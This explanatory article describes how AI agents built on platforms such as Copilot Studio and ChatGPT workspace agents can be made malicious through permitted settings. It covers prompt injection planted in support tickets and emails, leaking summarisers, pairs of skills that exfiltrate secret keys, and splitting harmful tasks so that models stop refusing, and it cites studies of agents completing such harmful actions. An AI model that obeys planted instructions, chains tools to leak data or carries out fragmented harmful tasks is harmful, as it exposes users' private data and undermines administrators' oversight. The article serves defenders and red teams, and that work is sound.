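# Malicious agent design: testing AI platforms with agents that abuse permitted settings

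## What can someone who builds an AI agent configure?

An AI agent is a language model with instructions, data and tools attached, so that it can act as well as answer, for example by looking up a record or sending an email. Making one used to be a job for programmers. Agent-building platforms let office staff, and sometimes the general public, make and share agents by picking options and describing what they want in ordinary language, with little or no code. Microsoft runs two such platforms, Copilot Studio and the simpler Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and OpenAI offers "workspace agents" to organisations that subscribe to ChatGPT. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had since May registered more than 50 million agents, both Microsoft's and other companies', in its tracking service, Agent 365.

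Malicious agent design means building an agent to cause harm, or to simulate harm in a test, entirely within a permitted configuration, meaning a combination of settings that the platform and the customer's administrator allow. Attackers do this, and so do red teams, who are authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses and want to know whether the platform's safeguards hold. Both groups have the same settings available as an honest builder, so an honest agent is the easiest place to see what those settings are.

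Microsoft described a help-desk agent in a February 2026 security post about common configuration mistakes. Someone on a support team builds the agent, gives it simple instructions and connects it to a company database to make its answers more useful. Suppose it handles questions from staff about laptops, passwords and open support tickets.

### Instructions, knowledge and tools

The builder first writes the agent's instructions, in ordinary prose rather than program code, to set its behaviour, tone, goals and limits. For the help desk, they might tell the agent to answer from the support manual and pass anything about payroll to a person. The model reads the instructions along with whatever the user types, and usually follows them. A user or hostile text can more easily divert an agent that has no instructions, and Microsoft lists missing instructions among its ten common mistakes.

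The builder can also add knowledge files, which the agent consults when it answers. Here they would be the support manual and perhaps a list of known faults. In 2024, the builder of a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT configured for a particular purpose, could upload 20 files of up to 512 megabytes each, according to *GPTRACKER*, a study by Shen, Shen and colleagues of OpenAI's public store for such agents. In Agent Builder, the files can stay in SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage. Microsoft has the agent leave out content from any document there that the person asking can't open.

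Tools let the agent do things. Many are connectors, ready-made links for reading from or writing to another service, such as email or file storage. Others use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching tools to language models. The help-desk agent needs one tool to read and create tickets and another to send email.

The model, rather than the builder or the user, normally chooses when to use a tool. According to Microsoft's training page *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*, the builder writes a short description of the tool, and the model compares it with the user's message to judge whether the tool fits. By default, the agent may use the tool at any time, and the model fills in the details from the conversation. For example, if an employee types that a screen has been flickering since Monday, the agent opens a ticket with the fault and the date already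 filled in. The builder can make the agent ask the user first, which Microsoft recommends for sensitive work and for changes on the user's behalf, but this setting is off by default.

OpenAI chose the opposite default. According to its help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, "write actions" (those that send, edit, post or delete something) require approval every time, although the builder can change this to never for some apps. The builder can also narrow a connector, for example so that the agent can email only addresses at the builder's company domain. Such a rule limits what the agent may request, but not what comes back. A ban on searching mail for the word "confidential" won't stop another, permitted search from returning a message that contains it.

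The builder can also add a skill, a reusable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. The support team might have one that lists the steps for replacing a lost phone. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* says that colleagues can share skills, people can upload ones they found elsewhere, and ChatGPT can use an installed skill without the user asking for it. OpenAI scans uploads and blocks some of them, but it tells customers that the scan doesn't replace their own review.

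Finally, the builder chooses what starts the agent. This can be a person typing a question, but OpenAI also lets builders start an agent on a schedule, from a message in the workplace chat service Slack, or from another program.

### Whose rights does the agent use?

The ticket database grants access only to accounts, so a help-desk agent has to act under somebody's account. That account, with its access rights, is the agent's delegated identity.

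The builder can usually choose whether the agent acts under the user's account or the builder's. For example, an intern might ask the help-desk agent for recent tickets about laptops. If the agent acts under the intern's account, the database returns only tickets that the intern could already open. If it acts under the account of the builder, who works in support and can see every ticket in the company, the intern may get all the recent laptop tickets, including one from the personnel department about a colleague who is about to lose their job. Microsoft warns administrators that an agent using the builder's credentials may let a user obtain information or carry out actions that only the builder's account permits.

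Even so, Copilot Studio offers both options unless an administrator removes one. According to Microsoft's February post, tools normally default to the user's credentials and builders who switch get a warning, but some tools default to the builder's credentials.

Some agents need the riskier option of shared credentials because they run when no user is present to sign in. Microsoft notes that scheduled and background agents stop working when an administrator forbids builders' credentials in Copilot Studio. Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in, so OpenAI requires a shared connection for every app that an agent uses there. OpenAI advises builders to set up that connection with a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and to give it no more access than the job needs. This is only advice, so a builder can still use a personal account if the administrator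 has allowed it.

A newer arrangement gives the agent its own account. Moore (2026) announced this for Copilot Studio in October, along with memory and triggers for recurring work, in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*. The agent then no longer uses a colleague's permissions, but somebody still has to decide what the new account can access.

### Sharing the agent, and what its user sees

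A new agent in Microsoft's Agent Builder is private. Its builder can share it with named people or groups, or with anyone in the organisation who has the link. To list it in the organisation's catalogue, where colleagues can find it by browsing, the builder submits it for review by an administrator. The administrator manages the catalogue version, but the builder can keep changing the separate version shared by link. ChatGPT's workspace agents have three similar sharing levels: private, anyone with the link, and the company directory.

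In Microsoft's story, the help-desk builder also turns off the sign-in requirement, reasoning that the agent is only for internal use and the data belongs to the employees. Anyone with the link can now use the agent. By Microsoft's count, this well-meant agent contains more than half of the ten mistakes in the post, and the company's security team would often get no signal that it exists.

An employee who opens the agent sees little of what the builder configured. They see the agent's name, the creator's name, a short description (at most 80 characters in Agent Builder), and sometimes a few suggested questions. The builder writes the description and the suggestions. Employees normally can't see the instructions. When Shen and colleagues collected data from the public GPT store, the instructions field came back empty because only an agent's builder could read it. Within a company, a builder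 can let colleagues view a custom GPT's settings through a permission listed in OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*.

Some requests bring up a consent prompt. If the agent needs another service under the user's account, it shows a sign-in card or may reuse a session that is already open. ChatGPT can also show an approval card before an action, naming the app and describing what it proposes to do. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* advises people to check the app, the action, and the account before they agree. But these prompts depend on the builder's earlier choices. If the agent runs on the builder's credentials and the builder has left confirmation off, the user gets an answer without seeing any prompt.

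### Four roles

Four parties share control over the help-desk agent. The platform owner, such as Microsoft or OpenAI, runs the service. The administrator works for the customer and sets the rules for its staff. The builder configures the agent, and the user talks to it.

| Role | Can change | Can see |
|---|---|---|
| Platform owner | The model, the options on offer and their defaults, and what its public store accepts | Agents that builders submit to the store, and users' reports about them |
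| Administrator | Who may build, share and publish; which connectors and actions are available; whose credentials agents may use | The organisation's agents and their activity, often including configurations and conversations |
| Builder | Instructions, files, tools, skills, identity, triggers and audience, within the administrator's limits | The agent's full configuration and figures on its use |
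| User | What to ask, and whether to sign in or approve an action when a prompt appears | The agent's description, its answers and any prompts |

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes a compliance service through which administrators can retrieve the full configuration of every workspace agent, a record of every change to it and a trace of every run. They can also take an agent down. Microsoft's *Share agents with other users* explains that only administrators can read conversation transcripts in Copilot Studio by default, though they can give others access.

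OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* states that builders cannot read the conversations people have with their custom GPTs. That assurance covers ChatGPT itself, but if the builder has linked the GPT to an outside service, relevant parts of what a user types may go to that service, and OpenAI does not audit or control what happens to them there.

A builder is often also a user of the same agent. In Copilot Studio, several people can share the builder's role, since co-authors can edit and publish an agent but can't delete it.

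### Text that the agent mistakes for an order

Someone with none of these roles can still influence the agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in the agent's input that the model mistakes for instructions. For example, someone outside the company might submit a support ticket about a broken printer and add a line telling the assistant to email the staff phone list to an outside address. The model receives both the ticket and its instructions as text, so it may treat the added line as an instruction and send the list with its email tool.

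Neither the builder of the help-desk agent nor the employee who asked for a summary of the day's tickets intended any of this. Tickets are one of several routes for such an attack. *Sharpening the Blade* (2026), by the security-testing firm Blueinfy, lists documents, emails, web pages and the output of other tools as places where a single planted instruction can set off unauthorised actions. The damage depends largely on the tools and identity the builder chose for the agent. Without an email tool, the help-desk agent could not have sent the phone list anywhere.

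### Custom GPTs, company agents and skills

Some products work differently from the help-desk agent, and the most important differences are where the agent runs and whose access rights it uses.

A custom GPT runs inside ChatGPT and starts every conversation without memory of earlier ones. It reaches other services either through apps that the user connects, with the user's rights, or through links to outside programs that the builder defines. OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023, and people made more than three million of them within two months. Much of the research on harmful agents concerns custom GPTs. OpenAI has scheduled their standard retirement date for 11 December 2026, with some workspaces keeping theirs until February 2027.

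Company agents, like the one at the help desk, also run on the vendor's service, but they run inside the customer's workspace and under rules set by the customer's administrator. They can work when nobody is using them. Depending on the settings, they use the permissions of the user, the builder, a shared account or an account of their own.

A skill runs wherever the chat or agent that loads it runs. It has no account of its own, so the model follows the skill's instructions using the connections and permissions already available there. What the same file can do may therefore vary widely from one user to another.

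OpenAI's replacement for the custom GPT is the plugin, which bundles skills with connected apps. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, some apps ask each user to sign in, while others use a connection set up by the administrator, and a plugin can include parts that run on the user's computer. Sharing a plugin does not give others its creator's access to the connected services. But an administrator can install a plugin automatically for the whole workspace, without users choosing it.

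### Where a safeguard can act

Between the builder's first choice and the agent's last action, a platform has five places to prevent harm or to catch it:

- Administrator policy removes options before anyone builds, for instance by withdrawing a connector or forbidding the use of builders' credentials.
- Review before publication puts a person or an automated check between a finished agent and a wider audience.
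- The model's refusals come into play during a conversation, when the model declines to follow a harmful instruction from the builder, the user or a document.
- Consent prompts let the user stop a sign-in or an action before it happens.
- Logs record configurations, changes and runs, so that an administrator can find a harmful agent and withdraw it.

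## What makes an agent malicious by design rather than misused?

Blueinfy's *Threat Simulation of AI Agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio*, an April 2026 case study of a test for a client it calls ACME, uses two categories. The testers built their own agents for both, using only connectors and policies that the client had approved. "Malicious Agent Design" covers agents "intentionally designed to bypass safeguards" through allowed configurations. "Misuse of Legitimate Agents" covers agents that were built for legitimate tasks but that the testers then manipulated through their inputs.

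Blueinfy's sales page distinguishes "rogue agents" from "misuse of authentic agents", and counts misconfigured agents as rogue. Blueinfy sells this kind of test, so it gains when companies worry about either category. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, instead uses "rogue agents" to mean agents that show misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, whether or not their builder was hostile.

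An agent is malicious by design when its builder intends harm, real or simulated, and configures the agent to cause it using settings the platform permits. If the builder of a harmful agent intended no harm, the agent is only badly configured. If the harm comes from a user's prompt or an email the agent read, rather than from the configuration, someone has misused a benign agent. A builder who has to break into the platform to get a setting is hacking the platform.

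In *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had already sorted attacks by whether the custom GPT, its user or both are malicious. In their example of a malicious GPT with an innocent user, someone asks for help with a tax form. The GPT corrects the grammar, but it also changes the person's Social Security number to a wrong one and secretly sends the data elsewhere. If only the user is malicious, they might try to extract the builder's private instructions. If both are, the GPT can distribute malware that the builder has uploaded and the user wants.

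Across these combinations, the researchers identified 26 possible attacks and confirmed 19, at least partly, in practice. They listed five channels through which data enters or leaves a custom GPT: conversation, files, the network, program commands and sign-ins to other services. A malicious GPT could use all five against an innocent user, while a malicious user of an honest GPT could attack through all but the sign-ins.

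This scheme has no separate category for an outsider who only plants text. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) adds one and stresses that such an outsider has no legitimate authority to direct the agent.

Authority is also the clearest difference between Blueinfy's two categories. The platform gives a builder authority over the agent, while a stranger who emails the agent has none. Training a model to follow its builder and ignore commands in the content it reads therefore protects an honest builder's agent. It does nothing against a malicious builder, and could even make that builder's agent more reliable.

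### Who intended it, when did it enter, and who could have stopped it?

These three questions separate malicious design from other ways an agent can do harm. They have a forerunner in research on ordinary software. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) sorted 50 documented flaws by how, when and where each one entered the system. It recorded intent because accidental and deliberate flaws may need different remedies. If most flaws are accidents, more code review and testing may work reasonably well. If the significant ones are deliberate, hiring more trustworthy programmers and doing more penetration testing may be better.

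| Case | Who intends harm? | When does it enter? | Who could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious agent design | The builder | Configuration | The administrator, by removing options or reviewing the agent; the platform owner, by providing those controls |
| Prompt injection | Whoever planted the text | Use | The builder, by limiting tools and access; the platform owner, by restricting what an agent can do after reading outside text |
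| A user's misuse of an honest agent | The user | Use | The platform owner, through the model's refusals; the builder, by narrowing the agent's job |
| Careless configuration | Nobody, though someone may exploit it later | Configuration | The builder; the administrator, by removing the risky option |
| Software flaw | Usually nobody, though someone may exploit it later | Before configuration, when programmers write the platform | The platform owner |
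| Misbehaving model | No person | Before configuration, in training, although the harm appears in use | The company that trained the model; the builder and administrator, by limiting its access |

Some researchers also use the term "direct prompt injection" when a hostile user types the malicious instruction into the chat. In the table, this counts as misuse by the user.

The last row covers two different problems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend, from a mistake, where the system doesn't know that harm will follow. Its example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance.

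Shah and colleagues use "misuse" more broadly than Blueinfy does, to cover any case in which a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. To the company that made the model, someone who builds a malicious agent is such a user. Malicious agent design is therefore misuse of the *model*, even though the *agent* is doing what it was built to do.

How a harmful request reaches the model affects whether the model refuses it. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports tests of agents on office workflows. When a malicious goal came openly in a user's request, every combination of model and agent software refused it. When the goal came inside emails, documents or tool outputs, most combinations were clearly vulnerable. Open requests also became highly effective once an automated attacker had optimised their wording. Neither test put the malicious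 goal in the builder's instructions, so the results can't be assumed to apply to agents that are malicious by design.

### Two email summarisers that leak

Suppose an employee uses an agent, built by a colleague, that summarises their inbox each morning. The company then discovers that summaries of the employee's email are reaching an outside server.

The colleague may have built the agent in good faith. In that case, a stranger planted text in an email to the employee, and the model mistook it for an instruction and sent the summary out. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that such an attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent.

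The colleague may instead have built the agent to leak. It summarises the inbox as promised but also sends a copy to a server the colleague chose. Blueinfy reports that it could produce both kinds of leak on its client's platform.

The employee probably can't tell which has happened, because the summary can look normal either way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a study of a public hacking competition with 41 scenarios, describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Planted text makes the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which looks harmless to the user.

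An investigator has to check the agent's configuration and the inbox, not just the summary. If the colleague was honest, the agent's instructions and tool settings don't mention the outside server. The hostile text is in a message in the inbox, and the leak can't start before that message arrives. Other people who use the same agent are unaffected unless they received a similar message. If the colleague built the agent to leak, the inbox may contain no hostile text. The cause is in the agent's instructions or tool settings, and the leak can affect everyone who uses the agent, starting from its first run or from a later edit.

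The investigator therefore needs the configuration, its change history and a record of what the model read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input, output and tool use. With only the configuration, an investigator could clear the colleague but might never find the email that caused the leak.

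The two cases also differ in who is to blame. The stranger is responsible for the planted text, although the honest colleague may have given the agent more access than a summariser needs. When a colleague builds the agent to leak, that colleague is to blame, and the company may be dealing with a personnel matter or a crime.

For the honest agent, the administrator can remove the hostile message and have the colleague narrow the agent's tools. Deleting the agent alone would leave other agents that read the same inbox exposed to the message. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A summariser that had just read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could.

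Deleting emails does nothing about the malicious agent, and the colleague who built it should not be trusted to adjust its tools. The administrator has to withdraw the agent, look for copies and check what else the colleague has built. A ban on sending data to unknown servers would help with both agents, but only if the administrator controls it, because a malicious builder would switch off any limit that builders can edit.

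### Older versions of the same problem

Programmers encountered simpler versions of both summarisers decades ago. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler could write debugging notes to any file the customer named. It also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the notes, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

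Hardy asks who is to blame. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to keep the two apart. The honest summariser is in a similar position because it holds the employee's access rights while it reads text from strangers.

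The malicious summariser corresponds to the Trojan horse, which Hardy mentions as the "companion problem". Landwehr and colleagues define a Trojan horse as a program that poses as a useful service but exploits its user's rights, which its author doesn't have, in a way the user doesn't intend. This definition fits an agent that runs under the employee's account. It fits less well when the agent runs on the builder's own credentials, because the agent then exploits what users tell it rather than what their accounts can access.

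Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy was for the customer to hand the compiler a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler could not then accidentally use the company's permission to write the customer's notes. David C argues that language models have no equivalent remedy. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data, which makes it an "inherently confusable deputy". Builders can reduce the risk and the damage, but David C advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

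Software designers also have a method for planning against a hostile insider. A "use case" describes a complete interaction with a system, such as withdrawing cash from a machine. McDermott and Fox (1999), in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, defined an abuse case as a complete interaction whose results harm the system, a person or program using it, or another stakeholder. Their example was an online teaching lab where a student might copy another student's solution. They advised adding a separate character, the Malicious Student, even though the same person also appears in the model as an ordinary student. They also wanted each abuse case to include the least abuse of privilege needed to cause the harm.

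The same method works for the help desk. Alongside the support worker who builds an agent, the designer adds a Malicious Builder with the same job and permissions, and asks what harm that person could do with no further permissions. A red team acts out this abuse case when it builds a malicious agent within permitted configurations.

Attacking with only what is already on a system is called "living off the land". Campbell and Graeber (2013) argued in a conference talk, *Living Off the Land*, that the easiest way for an intruder to hide in a company's Windows network was to use Microsoft's own administration tools. NSA's *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) describes attackers who use a system's existing tools rather than introduce malicious code. Real attackers now use the technique as well as testers, and according to *Joint Guidance Identifying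 and Mitigating LOTL*, government agencies have seen state-sponsored Chinese and Russian groups use it to keep access to critical infrastructure.

A malicious builder does something similar with approved connectors but, unlike an intruder on a Windows network, starts with authorized access.

### How can permitted settings bypass a safeguard?

"Bypass safeguards using only permitted features" sounds like a contradiction. If the platform allowed every setting, what did the agent bypass?

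Bishop, Engle and colleagues (2008) offer an answer in *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us*, their analysis of insider threats. In their example, a hospital authorises Yasmin to read medical records only to treat patients. The computer can't enforce that rule, because it can't determine why she opens a record, or even whether the person at the keyboard is Yasmin. It instead enforces the rule that the account "yasmin" may read medical records. If Yasmin reads them to sell the information to insurers, she breaks the hospital's rule while staying within the one the computer enforces.

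Bishop and colleagues distinguish four levels of policy:

- The ideal policy is what the organisation wants, including the purposes for which people may do things.
- The feasible policy is as much of the ideal as a computer system can express.
- The configured policy is what the administrator has actually set.
- The lowest level is what people can really do on the system, flaws included.

An insider threat exists wherever someone has more privileges at a lower level than at a higher one.

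Suppose a company wants its agents to email outsiders only on company business. No setting can limit email to company business, so the administrator allows outside email, and a malicious agent uses it to send out the contents of an inbox. The agent bypasses a safeguard in the sense that it defeats the purpose of the rules while obeying them as enforced.

Sometimes, though, a stricter setting exists and the administrator hasn't used it. For example, a company's agents may only need to write to three suppliers, and the platform could have limited them to those addresses. This is a gap between the feasible and the configured policy. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a former employee whose access nobody has removed. Blueinfy found that Copilot Studio's controls depend heavily on how the customer configures them, so a successful malicious agent may reveal an unused setting rather than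 a limit of the platform. A useful test report would specify which of the two it was, because the administrator can fix an unused setting the same day. If no setting could enforce the rule, the company has to have people review agents and monitor what they do, or give up the feature.

Whether a platform is flawed because it lets staff build such agents may depend on what the platform is for. Landwehr and colleagues thought that letting users install their own programs would be a flaw in an air traffic control system, but that forbidding it to the owners of personal computers would be ridiculously restrictive. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* repeats an objection to how Landwehr and colleagues count flaws, which is that when a system contains a virus, the flaw is the defect that let it in, not the virus. With a malicious agent, there may be no software defect, only an administrator's decision that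 the data was safe enough with that feature switched on.

### Cases that fit neither category

Suppose the honest colleague adds a skill from a public marketplace to the summariser, and the skill contains hidden instructions to leak information. The harm enters during configuration, as in malicious design, but the builder doesn't intend it. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) calls this "agentic supply chain compromise". Microsoft's red team considers this a new kind of failure because the component can change an agent's behaviour with plain-language instructions, without altering any program file.

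The three questions still work here if asked about the skill as well as the agent. The skill's author intends the harm and designed the skill to cause it. The builder is a victim who might have prevented the harm by checking the skill. Blueinfy's sales page also mentions "rug pulls", where a tool becomes malicious after people have come to trust it. The harm enters during use, so a check at installation would find nothing. Microsoft advises keeping every outside component at a fixed version and monitoring it for changes.

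The person named as an agent's creator may also not be the person who made it. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) showed that a software flaw let an outsider create a malicious agent under an honest employee's identity.

Intent is the hardest of the three questions to answer from records. An agent that sends summaries to an outside address may have been built to steal data, or it may be a clumsy way to keep a contractor informed. Landwehr and colleagues admit that "characterizing intention is tricky", though they add that nobody is likely to write a Trojan horse by accident. That argument is weaker on a platform where a few careless choices can produce an agent that sends private data to the wrong place. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) separates apps with "abusive potential", such as those with inconsistent descriptions or improper data practices,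 from apps whose developers intend harm. The first category could include these doubtful cases.

An administrator can withdraw the agent before deciding whether its builder meant harm. It makes sense to compare what the agent does with the description users saw before accusing the builder. A builder who disclosed there that summaries go to a contractor probably made a mistake, but leaving it out is more suspicious.

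## How can permitted features add up to harm?

Administrators usually approve features for agents one at a time. For example, an administrator might let agents read the user's inbox because staff want email summaries, and separately let agents send data to outside web addresses because a supplier's ordering system needs it. Nobody considers whether one agent may have both permissions, which are all a summariser needs to leak its user's email.

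### From a source to a destination

Security researchers describe this kind of harm as a flow of data from a source, such as an inbox or a ticket database, to a destination, such as an outside email address or another employee's chat window. The flow is harmful if the data is sensitive and its owner hasn't agreed to that destination. Each permission covers a single feature, such as reading an inbox or sending an email, but the harm depends on the whole path.

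Labeling each piece of data with the people who may read it can make "hasn't agreed" exact. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command-line tool for agents, gives the rule that only people who may read both sources may read something that combines them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a personnel ticket, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a repair log. A summary of the two may go only to Ben and Chloe. If the agent emails it to Dev, it causes a harmful flow of data, even though Dev could have opened the repair log.

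The same model covers damage to systems if the source is untrusted and the destination is sensitive, as when text from a stranger's email triggers a payment. Harm can also come from the order of actions rather than a flow of data. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested sequences of tool calls in which every step but the last looked harmless, and agents completed the harmful last step in 91.2% of cases on average.

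Honest developers also create harmful paths by accident. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) lists "cross-tool forwarding" among their recurring mistakes. A tool that reads email or web pages passes its output to a tool that sends or exports data. Nothing limits what is sent or where, and the path stays open for anyone to reuse.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves mathematically that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. The smallest example needs three capabilities, where having the first two unlocks the third. Approving components separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the system they form is safe. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

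### Twenty approvals, 96 pairs

Suppose a company has approved 12 data sources and 8 destinations in 20 separate decisions. An agent that may use all of them can move data from any source to any destination, so the company has allowed 12 × 8 = 96 pairs. A ninth destination would take one more approval and add 12 pairs. Most of the 96 are harmless, such as copying the support manual to the staff chat, but nobody has checked which ones aren't.

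Adding agents between the sources and destinations multiplies the paths again. Suppose the company also approves five agents that can each take data from any source and pass it to any destination. That makes 25 approvals in total and adds 12 × 5 × 8 = 480 indirect paths to the 96 direct ones. If data can pass through two different agents in turn, there are another 1,920 paths.

There are still only 96 pairs of endpoints, but the extra paths matter because a rule about one agent may not cover them. For example, the company might forbid any agent that reads personnel files from emailing outsiders. Neither agent breaks this rule if one reads the files and hands a summary to a second, which has never opened a personnel file and emails the summary to an outsider.

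Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, give a rough formula for how risk grows with the number of paths. If N paths lead to harm with average probability r, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. With r at one in a thousand, that chance is about 9% for 96 paths and 38% for 480. The formula treats failures as independent, though real ones aren't, and Xie and colleagues offer it only as an approximation for accounting.

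Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and used an automated scanner to label each with capabilities such as reading files or sending data over a network. They also listed ten combinations of capabilities that they considered dangerous. They then checked all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 skills that individually contained none of these combinations. The scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs because the two skills together had a dangerous combination. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged pairs combined file reading, a source of data, with network sending, which gives the data a destination.

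Most of the flags were false alarms. After two language models and then a person examined 200 of them, Wang and colleagues estimated that about 18% of all the flags were real risks. For file reading with network sending, only 2 of the 20 flags examined were real risks. They estimate that roughly 4% of all pairs are risky, which would still be more than 8,000 pairs. A reviewer can use a list of capabilities to find the pairs worth checking, but someone then has to work out whether sensitive data would pass between the two skills.

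### Harmless skills that cause harm together

*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of skills by running them. The researchers collected 4,000 public skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and SkillHub. They chose eight harmful outcomes, including stolen credentials, a hidden way back into the computer and destroyed files, and selected 70 pairs for each, 560 in all. Together, the two skills in a pair had to supply every capability the outcome required, but neither could supply them all alone.

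In one pair of skills, the first loads a program's settings from a file, including the secret keys for other services. The second sends whatever it receives to an outside web address. Both are ordinary tools that do what they claim. When an agent used them together, the keys went to the outside address.

Zhou and colleagues ran every pair of skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed tools and permissions. They counted an attack as successful only if the harmful outcome occurred there, whatever the agent wrote in its reply. They first tested the skills as downloaded, then automatically reworded one or both so that they worked together better. The table gives the average share of trials that ended in harm.

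| Model | Skills as downloaded | First skill reworded | Second skill reworded | Both reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.9% | 47.1% | 37.9% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.7% | 19.3% | 14.4% | 32.1% |

GPT-4o-mini's overall rate of 9.7% comes largely from one outcome, the theft of remote login keys, which had a rate of 42.9%. The rate was below 9% for each of the other seven outcomes. The model dates from 2024, so its figures are a poor guide to current models.

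The prompts behind these figures pointed the agent towards the second skill, so the rates overstate how often a user would run into this by accident. In a separate comparison where the prompts contained only an innocent task, the selected pairs, as downloaded, succeeded 17.0% of the time, against 3.1% for random pairs. Such accidents may therefore be fairly rare, but a malicious builder can select the pair and also write instructions that connect the two skills. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how well such instructions would work, because they put their hints in the user's request.

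Three security scanners checked the skills one at a time and passed about 98% of the originals and between 92% and 97% of the reworded versions. The scanners had little to find in the originals because the harm came from one skill's output becoming the other's input, and neither skill's files showed that.

Models differ widely in whether they complete such a path. Xie and colleagues tested nine models on 150 cases. Each case involved one skill that could find a target, such as a device or an access record, and another that could change it. The request was neutral and didn't tell the agent to chain the two. No model caused harm with only the first skill, and an average of 1.4% of trials led to harm with only the second. With both, the average was 33.6%, ranging from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5.5 caused harm in 48.1% of trials,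 compared with 4.4% for GPT-5.4.

A model can agree to do harm without a risky pair of skills installed. Wang and colleagues gave six models an openly harmful request to download and run a program. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, and in 11 of 18 with a risky pair. Installed features limit what an agent can do, but whether it does harm within those limits depends heavily on the model and the request.

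### Splitting a harmful task into innocent parts

*LLM Censorship* (2023) described a similar problem in chatbots before agents were common. With "mosaic prompts", a user asks for pieces of a program in separate conversations and assembles them into ransomware. Each piece is harmless, so a filter that examines one answer at a time has nothing to block. The paper argued for treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, because no filter could guarantee safety without severely limiting the model's usefulness.

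In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split the work of producing code with a security flaw between two models. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, had refused to write flawed code, but it wrote sound code when given an ordinary programming task. The weaker Llama 2 70B then edited that code to add the flaw. Together the models succeeded 43% of the time, compared with about 3% at most for either alone.

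Real attackers were using the method by 2025. In November of that year, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign whose operators had split their attacks into "small, seemingly innocent tasks" for Claude to carry out. The operators also told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm.

Better models haven't solved the problem. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, wrote 253 harmful office and computing tasks, such as tampering with invoices, and gave them to seven agents both whole and in parts. They cleared the conversation between parts, as if each came from a different account. Six of the agents, including ones running GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the divided ones. Those six fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks but 43% to 68% of the divided ones.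 When an agent failed at a divided task, it was usually because it made a mistake, not because it refused.

Monitoring that links evidence across accounts can help. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) detected divided attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor did, although the advantage shrank as innocent traffic grew.

In most of this work, the attacker is a user who splits a harmful task into parts and hands them out. A builder could make that split permanent by creating several agents and giving each one an innocent job. An administrator who reviews those agents separately would have trouble noticing the combined harm, just as a filter that checks one answer at a time does.

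### Borrowed rights, borrowed trust and hidden instructions

Harmful combinations work better on an agent-building platform than they would in a program that arrived from a stranger, for three reasons.

An agent can use access rights that its builder doesn't have. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) names the confused deputy as the central way honest agent tools fail. A malicious builder doesn't need to trick an honest tool into misusing its access, and can instead make an agent that runs under each user's account. The count of 96 pairs included "the user's inbox" as a single source, but if 200 employees use the agent, approving that source once covers 200 inboxes. Without the agent, the builder could have opened only their own.

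The agent also benefits from the platform's reputation. It may appear at the platform's real web address, under a familiar logo, so a careful employee who checks the address will find no sign of fraud. The address identifies the company that runs the platform, but the employee needs to know who built the agent. The CoPhish attack exploited this with an agent on a real Microsoft address.

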